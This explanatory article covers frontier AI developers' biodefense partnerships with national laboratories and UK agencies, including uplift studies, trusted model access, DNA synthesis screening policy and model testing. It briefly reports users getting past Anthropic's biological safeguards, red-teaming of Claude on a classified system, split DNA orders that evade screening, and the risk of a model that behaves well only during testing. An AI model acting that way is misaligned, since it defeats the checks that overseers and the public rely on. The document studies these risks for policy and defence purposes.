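# Frontier AI partnerships with government biodefense agencies and national laboratories

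## What the partnerships are and who takes part

Frontier AI partnerships in biodefense are arrangements between developers of the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the public bodies that work to prevent, detect and respond to biological threats. These threats may be natural, accidental or deliberate. In the United States the public partner is often a national laboratory, which the Department of Energy owns and a contractor usually runs. In some partnerships, government scientists test how much a model would help someone build a weapon. In others, they receive the model as a research tool, sometimes in a version that refuses fewer biological questions than the public one. Laboratories were testing models by 2024, and agreements to supply models for research followed in 2025.

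### The laboratories and their biodefense work

The Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories, each under one of its program offices. The Office of Science oversees ten, according to the department's *Office of Science National Laboratories*. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department in charge of nuclear weapons, oversees Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three laboratories that appear most often in agreements with AI developers.

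Sixteen of the 17 national laboratories share a legal form that *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (Gallo, 2026) describes for Congress. The government pays for the research and owns or funds the site, while a contractor employs the staff under a renewable agreement of up to five years. Many federal limits on pay and hiring do not apply. An AI developer that works with Los Alamos therefore deals with employees of Triad National Security, a partnership of Battelle Memorial Institute, the Texas A&M University System and the University of California, on a site that NNSA oversees.

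Federal purchasing rules also give these centers more access to sensitive and proprietary data than ordinary contractors have. In return, the centers must stay free of organizational conflicts of interest and fully disclose their activities to their sponsoring agency. These requirements matter for AI partnerships because a laboratory may be evaluating a company's model for danger while its own staff rely on that company's product.

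Biology is one part of the big laboratories' work. Los Alamos scientists use genomics and predictive modeling to look for pathogens in air, soil, plants, animals, food and wastewater, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Biosurveillance Gateway*. The laboratory also lists antimicrobial resistance and how pathogens interact with their hosts among the subjects of its Bioscience Division.

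Livermore leans more toward medical countermeasures, which are vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests for biological threats. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2024) lists early threat analysis and faster development of therapeutics among its growing fields, and says its chip-based DNA tests led to approved commercial diagnostics for tuberculosis and COVID-19. Its largest AI effort in the field, GUIDE, predates its use of chatbots. Livermore leads the program at the request of JPEO-CBRND, the Defense Department's office for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear defense. GUIDE combines machine learning with molecular simulation on supercomputers to design antibody candidates, a job that has typically taken years (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2024, annual report for fiscal 2023). JPEO-CBRND opened a laboratory at Livermore in August 2024 to test candidates quickly (JPEO-CBRND,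 2024), and MeriTalk reported plans for a supercomputer there dedicated to biological defense. A general model from OpenAI or Anthropic is thus one tool among many specialized ones at Livermore.

Other public bodies are smaller or have different responsibilities. The Department of Homeland Security sponsors the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center, which Battelle runs. The center spent about $50 million of federal research money in fiscal 2024, compared with $3.9 billion for all research at Los Alamos. In Britain, the UK Health Security Agency, the Animal and Plant Health Agency and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory do this work. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* describes a "Biothreats Radar" that supplies real-time data on biological incidents. The three British agencies are due to work with a new AI Biosecurity Lab,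 which the Cabinet Office announced in *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic are contributing credits and model access to the lab rather than cash, according to *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026).

### Why public models refuse, and whom that stops

Biology is dual-use, meaning that much of the knowledge needed to make a vaccine would also help someone make a weapon. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a Los Alamos study, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) point out that states can control the fissile material needed for nuclear weapons, whereas biological agents occur in nature and people of modest means can copy or alter them with common laboratory equipment. A lack of laboratory skill often holds back an untrained person more than a lack of knowledge does. A model that can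 coach a beginner through an experiment lowers that barrier, and specialists call the beginner's gain "uplift".

Developers respond with biological safeguards, such as training models to refuse some requests, checking who holds an account, and running classifiers, which are programs that flag concerning requests or answers. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, the company first treated a model as highly capable in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent with stronger safeguards. US law largely leaves the choice of safeguards to the companies. Congress has passed no broad regulation of AI, and the one federal biosecurity program with enforceable penalties covers only certain agents and toxins, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026).

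A classifier works on the text of a request, which rarely makes the purpose clear. Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, for example, intends to use an OpenAI model to screen mutant enzymes for therapies and to characterize emerging biological threats. A cautious classifier could well block the second kind of request, whoever sends it. It could also block a vaccine designer who asks how a virus escapes antibodies. The Congressional Research Service cites a September 2026 case in which Anthropic reported that people had got around its biological safeguards and regional restrictions. Anthropic described them as working scientists and did not assert that they meant harm. The case fits the complaint that safeguards obstruct honest research, but it also shows that people whom a company has barred can still gain access.

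The developers offer trusted access, which gives vetted users a stronger or less restricted model than the public receives, subject to conditions. OpenAI offers it through Rosalind Biodefense, a program built around GPT-Rosalind, its April 2026 life-sciences model. Anthropic gives verified users Mythos, which has fewer safeguards than Fable, the general release of the same underlying model.

### Two directions of exchange

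In one kind of partnership, the laboratory helps the developer by testing its model. Anthropic says its partnership began in April 2024, when NNSA and the national laboratories evaluated one of its models in a Top Secret system to see how it might add to nuclear risks or help reduce them. In July, OpenAI (2024) announced that Los Alamos would test whether GPT-4o helps experts and novices with biology lab work, using harmless tasks, such as putting foreign genes into bacteria, in place of dangerous ones. Earlier tests had used only written answers, which can't show whether someone who knows that a sample needs mass spectrometry can also run the machine. In those tests, GPT-4 gave "mild uplift", according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024).

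The published study was narrower than the plan. Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited ten laboratory employees with no bench experience and gave five of them ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five the internet alone. Three of the five with ChatGPT finished the three-day task on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with ChatGPT and three without. Ten people are too few for statistical significance, and experts helped participants who got stuck, so the result is consistent with uplift but does not establish it. OpenAI supplied models and insight into how they work, and the laboratory supplied expertise and experimental design, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025). Los Alamos paid for the work from its own research fund.

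Developers also supply models for laboratory scientists to use. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) set out an agreement to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer, for researchers from all three NNSA laboratories. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes OpenAI's reasoning models as running there. Livermore chose a commercial subscription to Anthropic's Claude and extended it to about 10,000 staff. Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise* lists biosecurity research and the analysis of biological releases into the air among the uses. A later agreement between Anthropic and the Energy Department, part of a federal science program called the Genesis Mission, could reach all 17 national laboratories.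 It includes early warning of pandemics, but its wording is tentative ("seeks to provide", "potential future arrangements").

A single partnership often involves both testing a company's models and using them for research. OpenAI said the Venado agreement built on its bioweapons-risk work with Los Alamos, and it expected the agreement to lead to wider safety testing. After the nuclear-risk test, Anthropic built a nuclear-risk classifier with NNSA, while Livermore became a customer. The Energy Department's 1,000 Scientist AI Jam in February 2025 also combined the two. Researchers from several laboratories tried models, including Claude, on problems from their own fields, and Anthropic said it would use their feedback to improve Claude.

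A developer therefore gets something back even when the laboratory is only a user. CSIS adds that the laboratories hold decades of archived data and can generate more by simulation, which is attractive to developers when good training material is scarce. This explains developers' incentives but does not show that any biodefense agreement hands over data for training. Anyone judging such an agreement would do well to check its terms on data and to consider testing separately from the supply contract, because bad test results are useful but a supplier has every reason to prefer good ones.

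### The case for equipping defenders

OpenAI holds that frontier AI "should meaningfully advantage" the people who build society's defenses. Some steps in the argument for this position are better supported than others.

The claim that general models will enable more people to do dangerous biology assumes that a model's advice improves what people can do in a laboratory. The largest direct test, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to work through molecular biology tasks. Those with AI models from mid-2025 had no statistically significant advantage in completing the full set of core tasks, although they did better at 16 of 17 steps. Together with the Los Alamos pilot, this is weak evidence that models help, and developers have since replaced the models tested. The Congressional Research Service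 also notes that biological designs produced by AI may not work.

The next argument is that safeguards will not be enough, because some attackers will get past the filters or find a model without them, so society also needs better detection and faster countermeasures. OpenAI seems to take this possibility seriously, since it offers up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats all of ChatGPT's biological safeguards. Natural outbreaks also create a need for detection and countermeasures. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which works on faster vaccine development and is receiving access to GPT-Rosalind, had reason to want that access because of the Ebola outbreak then under way.

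The argument then depends on a stronger model speeding up defensive work. It would do so if reading, design and analysis are what slow the work down, and if the public model's refusals get in the way. Someone still has to make and test each candidate physically, which is presumably why the Defense Department paid for a testing laboratory at Livermore. The partners' own statements are guarded. Livermore's Shankar Sundaram says the tools "may help" strengthen the scientific foundation for biodefense, and the partners whom OpenAI quotes give no figure for how much refusals had hindered their work.

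Finally, the developer must be able to give the stronger model to defenders without giving it to everyone else. This assumes that vetting is reliable, that only vetted users can get into the accounts, and that vetted teams do no dangerous work themselves. The Anthropic case of September 2026 suggests that a scientific job is not enough to show that a user can be trusted. A national laboratory poses fewer of these problems than an unknown start-up because it knows its staff and answers to a sponsor. Livermore's version of Claude also keeps audit logs and limits access by role. Whether the gain to defenders exceeds the added risk remains a matter of judgment. The two bench studies measured the gain to novices but not to vaccine designers or outbreak teams.

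### Timeline, 2024 to 2026

In the table, "announced" means a party has stated a plan or made an offer. "In use" means a participant or an outside observer reports that the activity is running or has taken place. "Published results" means the findings are public.

| Date | What happened | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | NNSA and national laboratories test an Anthropic model for nuclear risk on a Top Secret system | In use | Anthropic |
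| July 10, 2024 | OpenAI and Los Alamos plan a bench test of GPT-4o | Announced | OpenAI |
| January 30, 2025 | OpenAI agrees to put a reasoning model on Venado for three NNSA laboratories | In use | OpenAI; CSIS |
| February 2025 | Scientists from several laboratories try out models at the 1,000 Scientist AI Jam | In use | Anthropic |
| July 2025 | Livermore extends Claude to about 10,000 staff | In use | Anthropic |
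| After July 2025 | Anthropic and the Energy Department agree on a multi-year Genesis Mission partnership | Announced | Anthropic |
| December 15, 2025 | Los Alamos scientists report the ten-person pilot with ChatGPT o1 | Published results | Romero-Severson and colleagues |
| By June 2026 | OpenAI starts Rosalind Biodefense and offers GPT-Rosalind to selected US and allied government teams | Announced | OpenAI |
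| October 24, 2026 | Britain launches the AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in company commitments | Announced | Cabinet Office |

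## What government plans ask for and what has been carried out

The first agreements to supply models came before the national plans. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to put a model on Venado, six months before the White House published America's AI Action Plan. That plan's biosecurity provisions mostly concern matters other than supplying models, such as who may buy synthetic DNA and who tests new models for danger. Britain's October 2026 plan addresses supply more directly, setting up an organization to use frontier models against biological threats and counting the developers' credits toward that organization's resources.

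### What the American plan covers

The AI Action Plan has three provisions under the heading "Invest in Biosecurity" and several others that touch on biology. *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, reviews these provisions, some of which the research center had recommended. The plan assigns much of the work to three federal bodies. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) coordinates science policy. In the Commerce Department, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical standards, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models.

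| Provision | Who leads | Deadline or penalty | Does it supply models to laboratories? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federally funded institutions buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers | White House, with NIST for the standards | August 2025, under a separate executive order; loss of federal funding, under the policy of November 2026 | No |
| DNA suppliers share data to spot malicious customers | OSTP | None given | No |
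| Government tests frontier models for national security risks | CAISI, with national security agencies | None given | No, though government scientists work with the models |
| Testbeds for trying out AI systems in secure settings | Energy Department and National Science Foundation | None given | Indirectly |
| Secure computing for AI work on restricted federal data | Energy Department and National Science Foundation | None given | Indirectly: it offers a place to run them |
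| Researchers gain access to companies' models and computing | National AI Research Resource pilot | None given | Yes, for researchers in general |

None of these provisions directs an agency to give biodefense teams better models. The closest one concerns the National AI Research Resource, a pilot program that gives researchers access to computing, data and models contributed by companies. The program serves researchers in general and would not give vaccine teams priority. Hopkins considers it practical to rely on companies for these resources because Congress had not fully funded or authorized the program. She adds that a shortage of computing and data hurts small research groups and start-ups most.

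The plan would have the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation build secure computing facilities where researchers can use models with restricted data. Without that data, a general model is of limited use to a biodefense team. Hopkins wants access rules to come with the new facilities. She is particularly concerned about new data on how pathogens spread or escape immunity, since automated laboratories could soon produce it in bulk. She proposes that CAISI identify the datasets that could enable a pandemic, and that scientists accept managed access to them as a condition of federal money or computing. She would also control access to model outputs that raise pandemic risk. Whatever the government decides, a laboratory that installs a frontier model beside its pathogen data will have to settle who can use the data and see the model's outputs.

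Models have reached the laboratories mainly by other routes. Los Alamos and Livermore made their own arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and Anthropic's later agreement with the Energy Department is part of the Genesis Mission. The Trump administration launched the mission in November 2025 to apply AI to American research, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The Genesis Mission therefore gives officials more of a policy basis for a supply agreement than the plan's biosecurity section does.

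### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

An AI model can propose a DNA sequence, but using it still requires the physical molecule. Laboratories have long ordered synthetic DNA online from specialist companies, and some now make it themselves on benchtop machines. Synthesis screening means checking these orders, and the customers who place them, for danger. It appeals to governments because it can stop a dangerous order even if the customer designed the sequence with a foreign model or one with no safeguards.

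Screening software that looks for resemblance to known pathogens and toxins may miss a new sequence that does the same harm. The Congressional Research Service cites NIST's warning that AI could design sequences of concern that current tools can't detect. A federal standard was due to require suppliers, starting October 13, 2026, to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they resemble nothing on a government list. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reports that eleven days before the change, the government had still not issued the guidance it had promised suppliers.

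That was one of several delays. In April 2024, OSTP had released a framework that required recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders. President Trump's Executive Order 14292 of May 2025, which also restricts dangerous pathogen research, called for a new version. ASPR, the federal health preparedness office, posted a notice on its page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that agencies would revise or replace the framework. Hopkins expected the new text by August 1, 2025, but it didn't come. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service could not determine whether the government had issued two overdue replacement policies.

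Both now have replacements. The November edition of the Congressional Research Service brief lists a policy on high-risk life sciences research, which the White House released in July 2026, and the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NASS), which followed on November 5. The NASS carries out the first provision in the Action Plan's biosecurity section. It came 15 months after the executive order's deadline, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that wants Congress to extend the rule.

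Under the NASS, anyone who receives federal life sciences money, directly or through another recipient, must buy synthetic DNA and RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must verify its customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA and RNA, with software that NIST has verified. The supplier must also report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A benchtop synthesizer must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. NIST also maintains the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them, and it will test the screeners and suppliers by trying to defeat them.

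The older framework relied largely on suppliers to vouch for themselves. The new policy links compliance to federal payments under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years. NTI notes that one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

At the end of 2026, the policy is in place without much of the system it depends on. Its requirements phase in over 340 days and take full effect in October 2027. Before then, NIST has to write the standards and verify the screeners, duties that the policy makes "subject to the availability of funding".

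A biodefense team that works with an AI developer should plan for the NASS, even though the policy does not cover model access. If the team or a university partner receives federal life sciences money, any antibody or test that a model helps design must go through a certified supplier. Pathogen work is also more likely than most research to involve orders that a screener flags, and the supplier's customer checks could then use up the time saved in design. A team can reduce that risk by settling its credentials with a supplier before an outbreak.

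Specialists have broadly welcomed the policy, with reservations. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*, gives the views of three, including Drew Endy of Stanford and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Endy sees real progress in the move from voluntary to verified screening, but doubts that NIST will have the money to do so much so quickly. Esvelt thinks the policy will make misuse harder, but he is concerned about the 50-nucleotide threshold, since a terrorist could buy many shorter pieces from different suppliers and join them. He also expects a great deal of extra work for institutions' biosafety officers.

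Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that people can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it from scratch. The policy also leaves out the benchtop machines that laboratories already own, and it encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy them back or exchange them. Gronvall considers screening necessary but would put more money into vaccines, hospital preparedness and other measures that help in a natural pandemic as well as a deliberate one. The biosecurity section of the American plan, however, deals mostly with preventing an attack and contains very little on responding to an outbreak.

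### Orders split between suppliers

Esvelt's example of the short pieces is one form of split ordering, in which a customer divides a dangerous sequence into fragments and orders them from different companies. Longer fragments can also pass screening, because no supplier knows what its competitors have sold to the same person. To address this, the Action Plan calls for OSTP to bring government and industry together to develop a way for suppliers to share data about potentially fraudulent or malicious customers.

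Hopkins proposes that NIST appoint a third party, inside or outside government, to run a database that receives reports of possible split orders and other attempts at concealment. Suppliers could not search the database, which would protect their customers' privacy and keep one company from inspecting another's orders. She expects that Congress would have to pay for it.

The NASS covers part of this. Verified screeners will send flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and NIST will standardize the procedure. But reporting orders that already look suspicious does not reveal a set of fragments that each look harmless. Detecting those requires comparing orders across companies, and the Congressional Research Service's account of the new policy mentions no shared database. On that evidence, OSTP has not yet delivered the mechanism the plan describes.

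### Buyers without federal money

The NASS is enforced through federal funding, so companies, private laboratories and individuals without such funding can buy from suppliers that don't follow it. Suppliers that serve customers with and without federal funding may choose to screen everyone. NTI argues that suppliers selling only to private buyers have little reason to bear the cost of screening. They can also undercut the firms that do screen. The NASS encourages screening of all orders but provides no means of enforcing it.

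The same limit applies abroad, although the American market may have some influence there. A foreign company that wants to sell to federally funded laboratories has to meet the American standard, and it may find it simpler to screen all its orders the same way. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects this incentive to spread screening more readily than diplomacy would, and discusses parallel initiatives in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. But the incentive has no effect on suppliers that are content to sell only to other customers, and a careful attacker would presumably order from one of them.

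Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, could cover the rest of the market. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Senate bill in January 2026. It would have the Secretary of Commerce require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, and would set up a place at NIST to test biosecurity tools, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills early in its next term, with binding rules within a year of enactment and a review every two years. A law would also last longer than the NASS, which a later administration can revise. Hopkins sees obstacles in congressional gridlock and in regulatory capture, where regulated companies come to shape the rules in their own interest.

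In June 2026, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling on Congress to require screening, alongside Nobel laureates, national security specialists and leaders of American DNA manufacturers. The Foundation for American Innovation, which helped to organize the letter, describes it in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The developers have good safety reasons to support screening, since it can catch a customer whom their own filters missed. They also have little to lose. The Congressional Research Service observes that the NASS places its duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, and not necessarily on the companies whose models help to design the sequences.

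### Testing new models

The third biosecurity provision, on testing, applies to AI developers, but only with their consent. CAISI leads the work with agencies that have expertise in biological risks, and it manages voluntary agreements under which it tests models for capabilities that may threaten national security. It is also responsible for building the tests and keeping them current. The provision sets no deadline for testing a model and no penalty for a developer that declines.

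How much CAISI should test is disputed. Hopkins argues for a narrow program aimed at pandemics. CAISI would first decide which outcomes matter most, then identify the abilities a model would need to cause them, and then design tests for those abilities. Frontier developers already run large sets of biological evaluations, and she doubts that a public body could afford to keep doing the same. Under her approach, a model could pass and still offer help with a smaller attack. That trade-off seems reasonable for a body with a limited budget, as long as officials don't take a pass to mean that a model is safe in general.

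She also wants CAISI to look beyond chatbots. A general language model mainly increases the number of people who could make a known pathogen, while a specialized biological model, trained on data such as DNA sequences, might help an expert design a new one that evades existing vaccines or surveillance. The largest specialized model when she wrote was Evo 2. At 40 billion parameters, it was smaller than frontier systems, but its training data could make it more concerning in biology. General models can now operate these specialized ones. A frontier model connected to Livermore's design tools may therefore be able to do things it could not do when CAISI or the developer tested it alone, so a national laboratory should have the combined system tested.

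To support the testing program, the plan also calls for federal agencies to recruit leading AI researchers, including for CAISI and the Energy and Defense Departments, and for CAISI to hold meetings at least twice a year where agencies and researchers compare their methods. Hopkins would prefer recruits who know both biology and AI, since generalists may not be able to judge whether a model's laboratory advice would work. She also warns that a hostile state could build a model that behaves well during testing but causes harm once in use. Passing a test offers little protection against that, which is one reason the plan has CAISI study foreign systems for hidden behavior.

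The government has not required such reviews by law, and in May 2026 President Trump postponed an order on reviewing new models. The Congressional Research Service describes frameworks that the companies have put forward themselves. OpenAI published one in May that covers its assessment of biological and other risks. Anthropic's June proposal to governments would have frontier developers test their models for catastrophic risks, publish the findings and answer to a government agency.

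A laboratory therefore can't assume that CAISI has tested a given model, or that the developer would have to submit the next version. It has reason to ask about government testing before signing a supply agreement. The agreement can require the developer to share test results and to give notice when the model changes.

### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

On October 24, 2026, the British government announced a plan that is closer to what a biodefense team would want. John Healey, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, allotted £165 million to the National AI Biosecurity Initiative. According to WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), £100 million is for the AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million is for strengthening surveillance and developing medical countermeasures for priority pathogens. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more in credits and support.

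The lab's mission is to strengthen biosecurity with frontier AI. It will begin by building tools to detect new threats early and to develop vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures faster. The Cabinet Office calls it the world's first dedicated AI biosecurity organization, though a national laboratory such as Livermore has done similar work for years as one program among many.

The lab will be an independent nonprofit with enough autonomy, in the Cabinet Office's words, to "move with the speed and focus of a frontier AI–bio company". A scientific advisory committee will draw its members from universities, industry and charities. The government hopes to add philanthropic money to the public funds over time. Reid (2026) sees the lab as part of a wider strategy of setting up AI institutions outside existing departments (*UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, a Bloomberg report that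 should say pounds, not euros). One reason may be pay, since such institutions compete with AI companies for staff. But the lab will be separate from the agencies that respond to outbreaks, so it will need good working links with them.

The initiative joins the lab with Britain's health security, animal health and defence science agencies, and the lab is also to support the country's national biosecurity centres. A separate £1 billion investment, announced under the government's 2025 National Security Strategy, funds the network of centres, according to the official page *Network of National Biosecurity Centres*. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency will work with the lab on health emergencies and on how to regulate AI-designed medicines.

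The arrangement separates using AI companies' models from testing them for danger, two jobs that American laboratories often combine. Britain's AI Security Institute already evaluates frontier models regularly and will receive another £120 million in the same package. The lab's first tasks do not include such testing, so its staff can depend on OpenAI's and Anthropic's products without also having to judge whether those products are safe to release. The separation is less complete in medicine, where a body that relies on the two companies' support will help to inform rules on AI-designed drugs. Disclosing that support in any advice to the regulator would be a simple precaution.

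The announcement named no director, site or start date and gave no period over which the lab would spend the £100 million, as Stan noted. The advisory committee's members have yet to be named. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised trusted access, OpenAI through its Rosalind Biodefense program, but Google DeepMind has said only that it will "look to provide" its models. It's unclear who will approve projects that need a model with fewer biological safeguards, or whether staff of the three public agencies will be able to use the models themselves. These details matter to anyone who wants to copy the arrangement, because £100 million would pay for a very different organization over two years than over ten.

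### What credits pay for

OpenAI will give the lab £100 million in compute and model credits, which are prepaid allowances for using a company's services. Anthropic will give up to £100 million in model credits, access and dedicated technical support. If both provide the full amounts, the lab will be able to use two-thirds of its announced £300 million only with these two companies.

Credits are useful for computing work. Researchers could have a model read outbreak reports in many languages, write software for analyzing genomes or compare thousands of possible antibodies, at a scale that a public agency might not approve from its own budget. Technical support helps too, since an agency may have few people who know how to connect a model to its data. Credits don't pay for salaries, rent, DNA, laboratory animals or clinical trials. The cash for those must come from the £100 million of public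 money, philanthropy or partners, some of whom may draw on the separate £65 million for surveillance and countermeasures.

The credits can't yet be compared pound for pound with the public contribution, because the Cabinet Office doesn't say when they expire or how the companies will price them. If the companies count them at the price an ordinary customer pays, the credits cost them less than the stated £200 million. The lab would then receive the full £200 million of value only if it would otherwise have bought that much, and any credits it doesn't use are worth nothing to it.

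A more serious worry is that a team with free use of two companies' models will come to depend on them, building its software, methods and training around them. When the credits run out, the team must either pay the going price or spend time and money moving elsewhere. Credits may also shift research toward problems that suit a language model and away from duller needs such as sampling equipment or laboratory staff. The companies also gain a close relationship with the government, whose ranks already overlap with their own. Reid quotes praise for the lab from Matt Clifford, who leads international affairs at Anthropic and used to advise the Prime Minister on AI.

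The lab can reasonably defend taking the credits. It has two main suppliers, and it expects to work with Google DeepMind and with Basecamp Research, a British company that will share its biological models and expertise. Its public money is cash, which it can spend on a competitor's product or on models that it runs itself. If it refused the credits, it would still need frontier models and would have to buy access from the same few companies, leaving less money for experiments. Hopkins similarly defends company contributions to the American research pilot on the grounds that researchers are better off with borrowed resources than with a public program that lacks money.

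The reply holds only if the lab is able to switch suppliers. Having several suppliers offers little protection if each research team builds its work around one of them, and a public cash grant offers little if salaries and equipment use it up. A government that accepts credits can lower the risk by agreeing on the expiry date and the later price at the outset, setting aside cash for model use after the credits end, and having teams periodically test their main tasks on a second supplier's model. It should also settle whether the credits cover new models, since an allowance tied to the models of 2026 would lose much of its value well before a vaccine program ended.

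## Testing a model for weapons risk with a national laboratory

Before scientists rely on a model, someone has to test how much it would help a person who wanted a weapon. Developers do much of this testing themselves. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed, and biodefense experts graded the plans. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher and made far fewer critical errors than those without it. A company can run such a trial with outside experts and no security clearance.

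Nuclear weapons risk is harder for a company to test. The knowledge needed to tell a dangerous answer from a textbook one is often secret, so a developer's staff cannot write the hardest questions or recognize a correct answer. Testing requires people with security clearances and a computer system approved for classified work. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, Marina Favaro, who leads national security policy at Anthropic, argued that the federal government has expertise in this area that industry lacks.

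Far less of biology is secret, but governments know more than companies about what hostile groups are planning, and a national laboratory has the benches, instruments, safety staff and ethics board to study people doing laboratory work. Still, no laboratory can test the entire risk. An attacker would have to obtain materials, make and test an agent, and then release it. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra explains that researchers rely on snapshots because the whole path is hard to test.

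### OpenAI's study at Los Alamos

The study that OpenAI and Los Alamos announced in July 2024 aimed to take such a snapshot in a working laboratory. OpenAI's earlier *Building an early warning system for LLM aided biological threat creation* described a written test taken by 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and by 50 students. Researchers randomly assigned people in each group to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4.

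For the bench test at Los Alamos, OpenAI planned tasks such as growing cells and separating them in a centrifuge, and meant to measure how much GPT-4o improved people's accuracy and their chances of finishing. Voice and vision were central to the plan, since a novice who doesn't know what a piece of equipment is called can point a camera at it and ask about it aloud. OpenAI wrote mostly about helping scientists use models safely, while Los Alamos National Laboratory put more weight on the danger that a model could help non-experts create a biological threat.

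The ten-person pilot that Romero-Severson and colleagues published in December 2025 appears to be the result of this plan. The paper doesn't mention the 2024 announcement, but one of its authors, Nick Generous, spoke for Los Alamos when the plan came out. The acknowledgments also thank Tejal Patwardhan, a technical lead at OpenAI whom Axios' *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab* (2024) quoted about the plan. However, the paper contains no results for experts and no scores for the voice and video version of ChatGPT, both of which were part of the study as announced.

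The researchers dropped voice and video because early volunteers found the interface distracting and fell back on text. The model also made mistakes about equipment, often telling people to press a red button on machines that had none. Switching to ChatGPT o1, with typed questions, seemed to solve these problems, although its long answers slowed people down.

Participants had to put a gene for proinsulin, the precursor of insulin, into bacteria, grow the bacteria and get them to make the protein. On the first attempt, the groups differed mainly on the second of the three days. After both attempts, mass spectrometry, the strictest measure, confirmed the protein for three people in the ChatGPT group and two in the other.

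One problem was that the task was too easy. If most people can finish with the internet alone, a model has little room to make a difference. Anthropic had the same problem in a 2024 laboratory pilot with eight people. It saw no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those without Claude. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest making the task harder with time limits or incomplete supplies. They also suggest splitting it into independent stages, so that someone who fails on the first day can still attempt the second day's work, and researchers can see which stages the model helps with.

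Their more debatable advice is to give up on statistical significance and record in detail how people use the model and where they go wrong. Watching volunteers was useful because it showed the team how much depends on operating the equipment. The team suggests that models could refuse to give specific instructions for common laboratory machines, though students in teaching laboratories would run into the same refusals. But a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much the model helps, and ten people are too few to measure that. By the team's own rule of thumb, a study needs at least 100 people with the model if the imagined attacker is very persistent. Even with 100 people, if each had a 1 percent chance of succeeding, the chance of seeing any success would be only about 63 percent.

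A study like this takes weeks to months, too long to repeat for every new model. The Los Alamos team would therefore run one or more large studies, find the points where a model helps and turn them into simulated tests for later models. Linking tests to laboratory results in this way would make written scores easier to interpret. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 troubleshooting questions, while recent models scored 55 to 61 percent. Yet Active Site's trial of 153 novices found no significant uplift in laboratory work. Evaluators don't yet have a settled federal guide to these studies. NIST released a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on November 24 and is taking comments until February 22. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which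 the agency now uses in place of "AI".

### NNSA's tests and the nuclear classifier

NNSA's tests of Claude led to a working safeguard. In April 2024, the agency's specialists began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet on a Top Secret system, trying to get dangerous information out of the model as an adversary would. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a Top Secret environment. The specialists were then to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot that ran through February 2025. Axios reported that Anthropic did not disclose the findings because they were sensitive.

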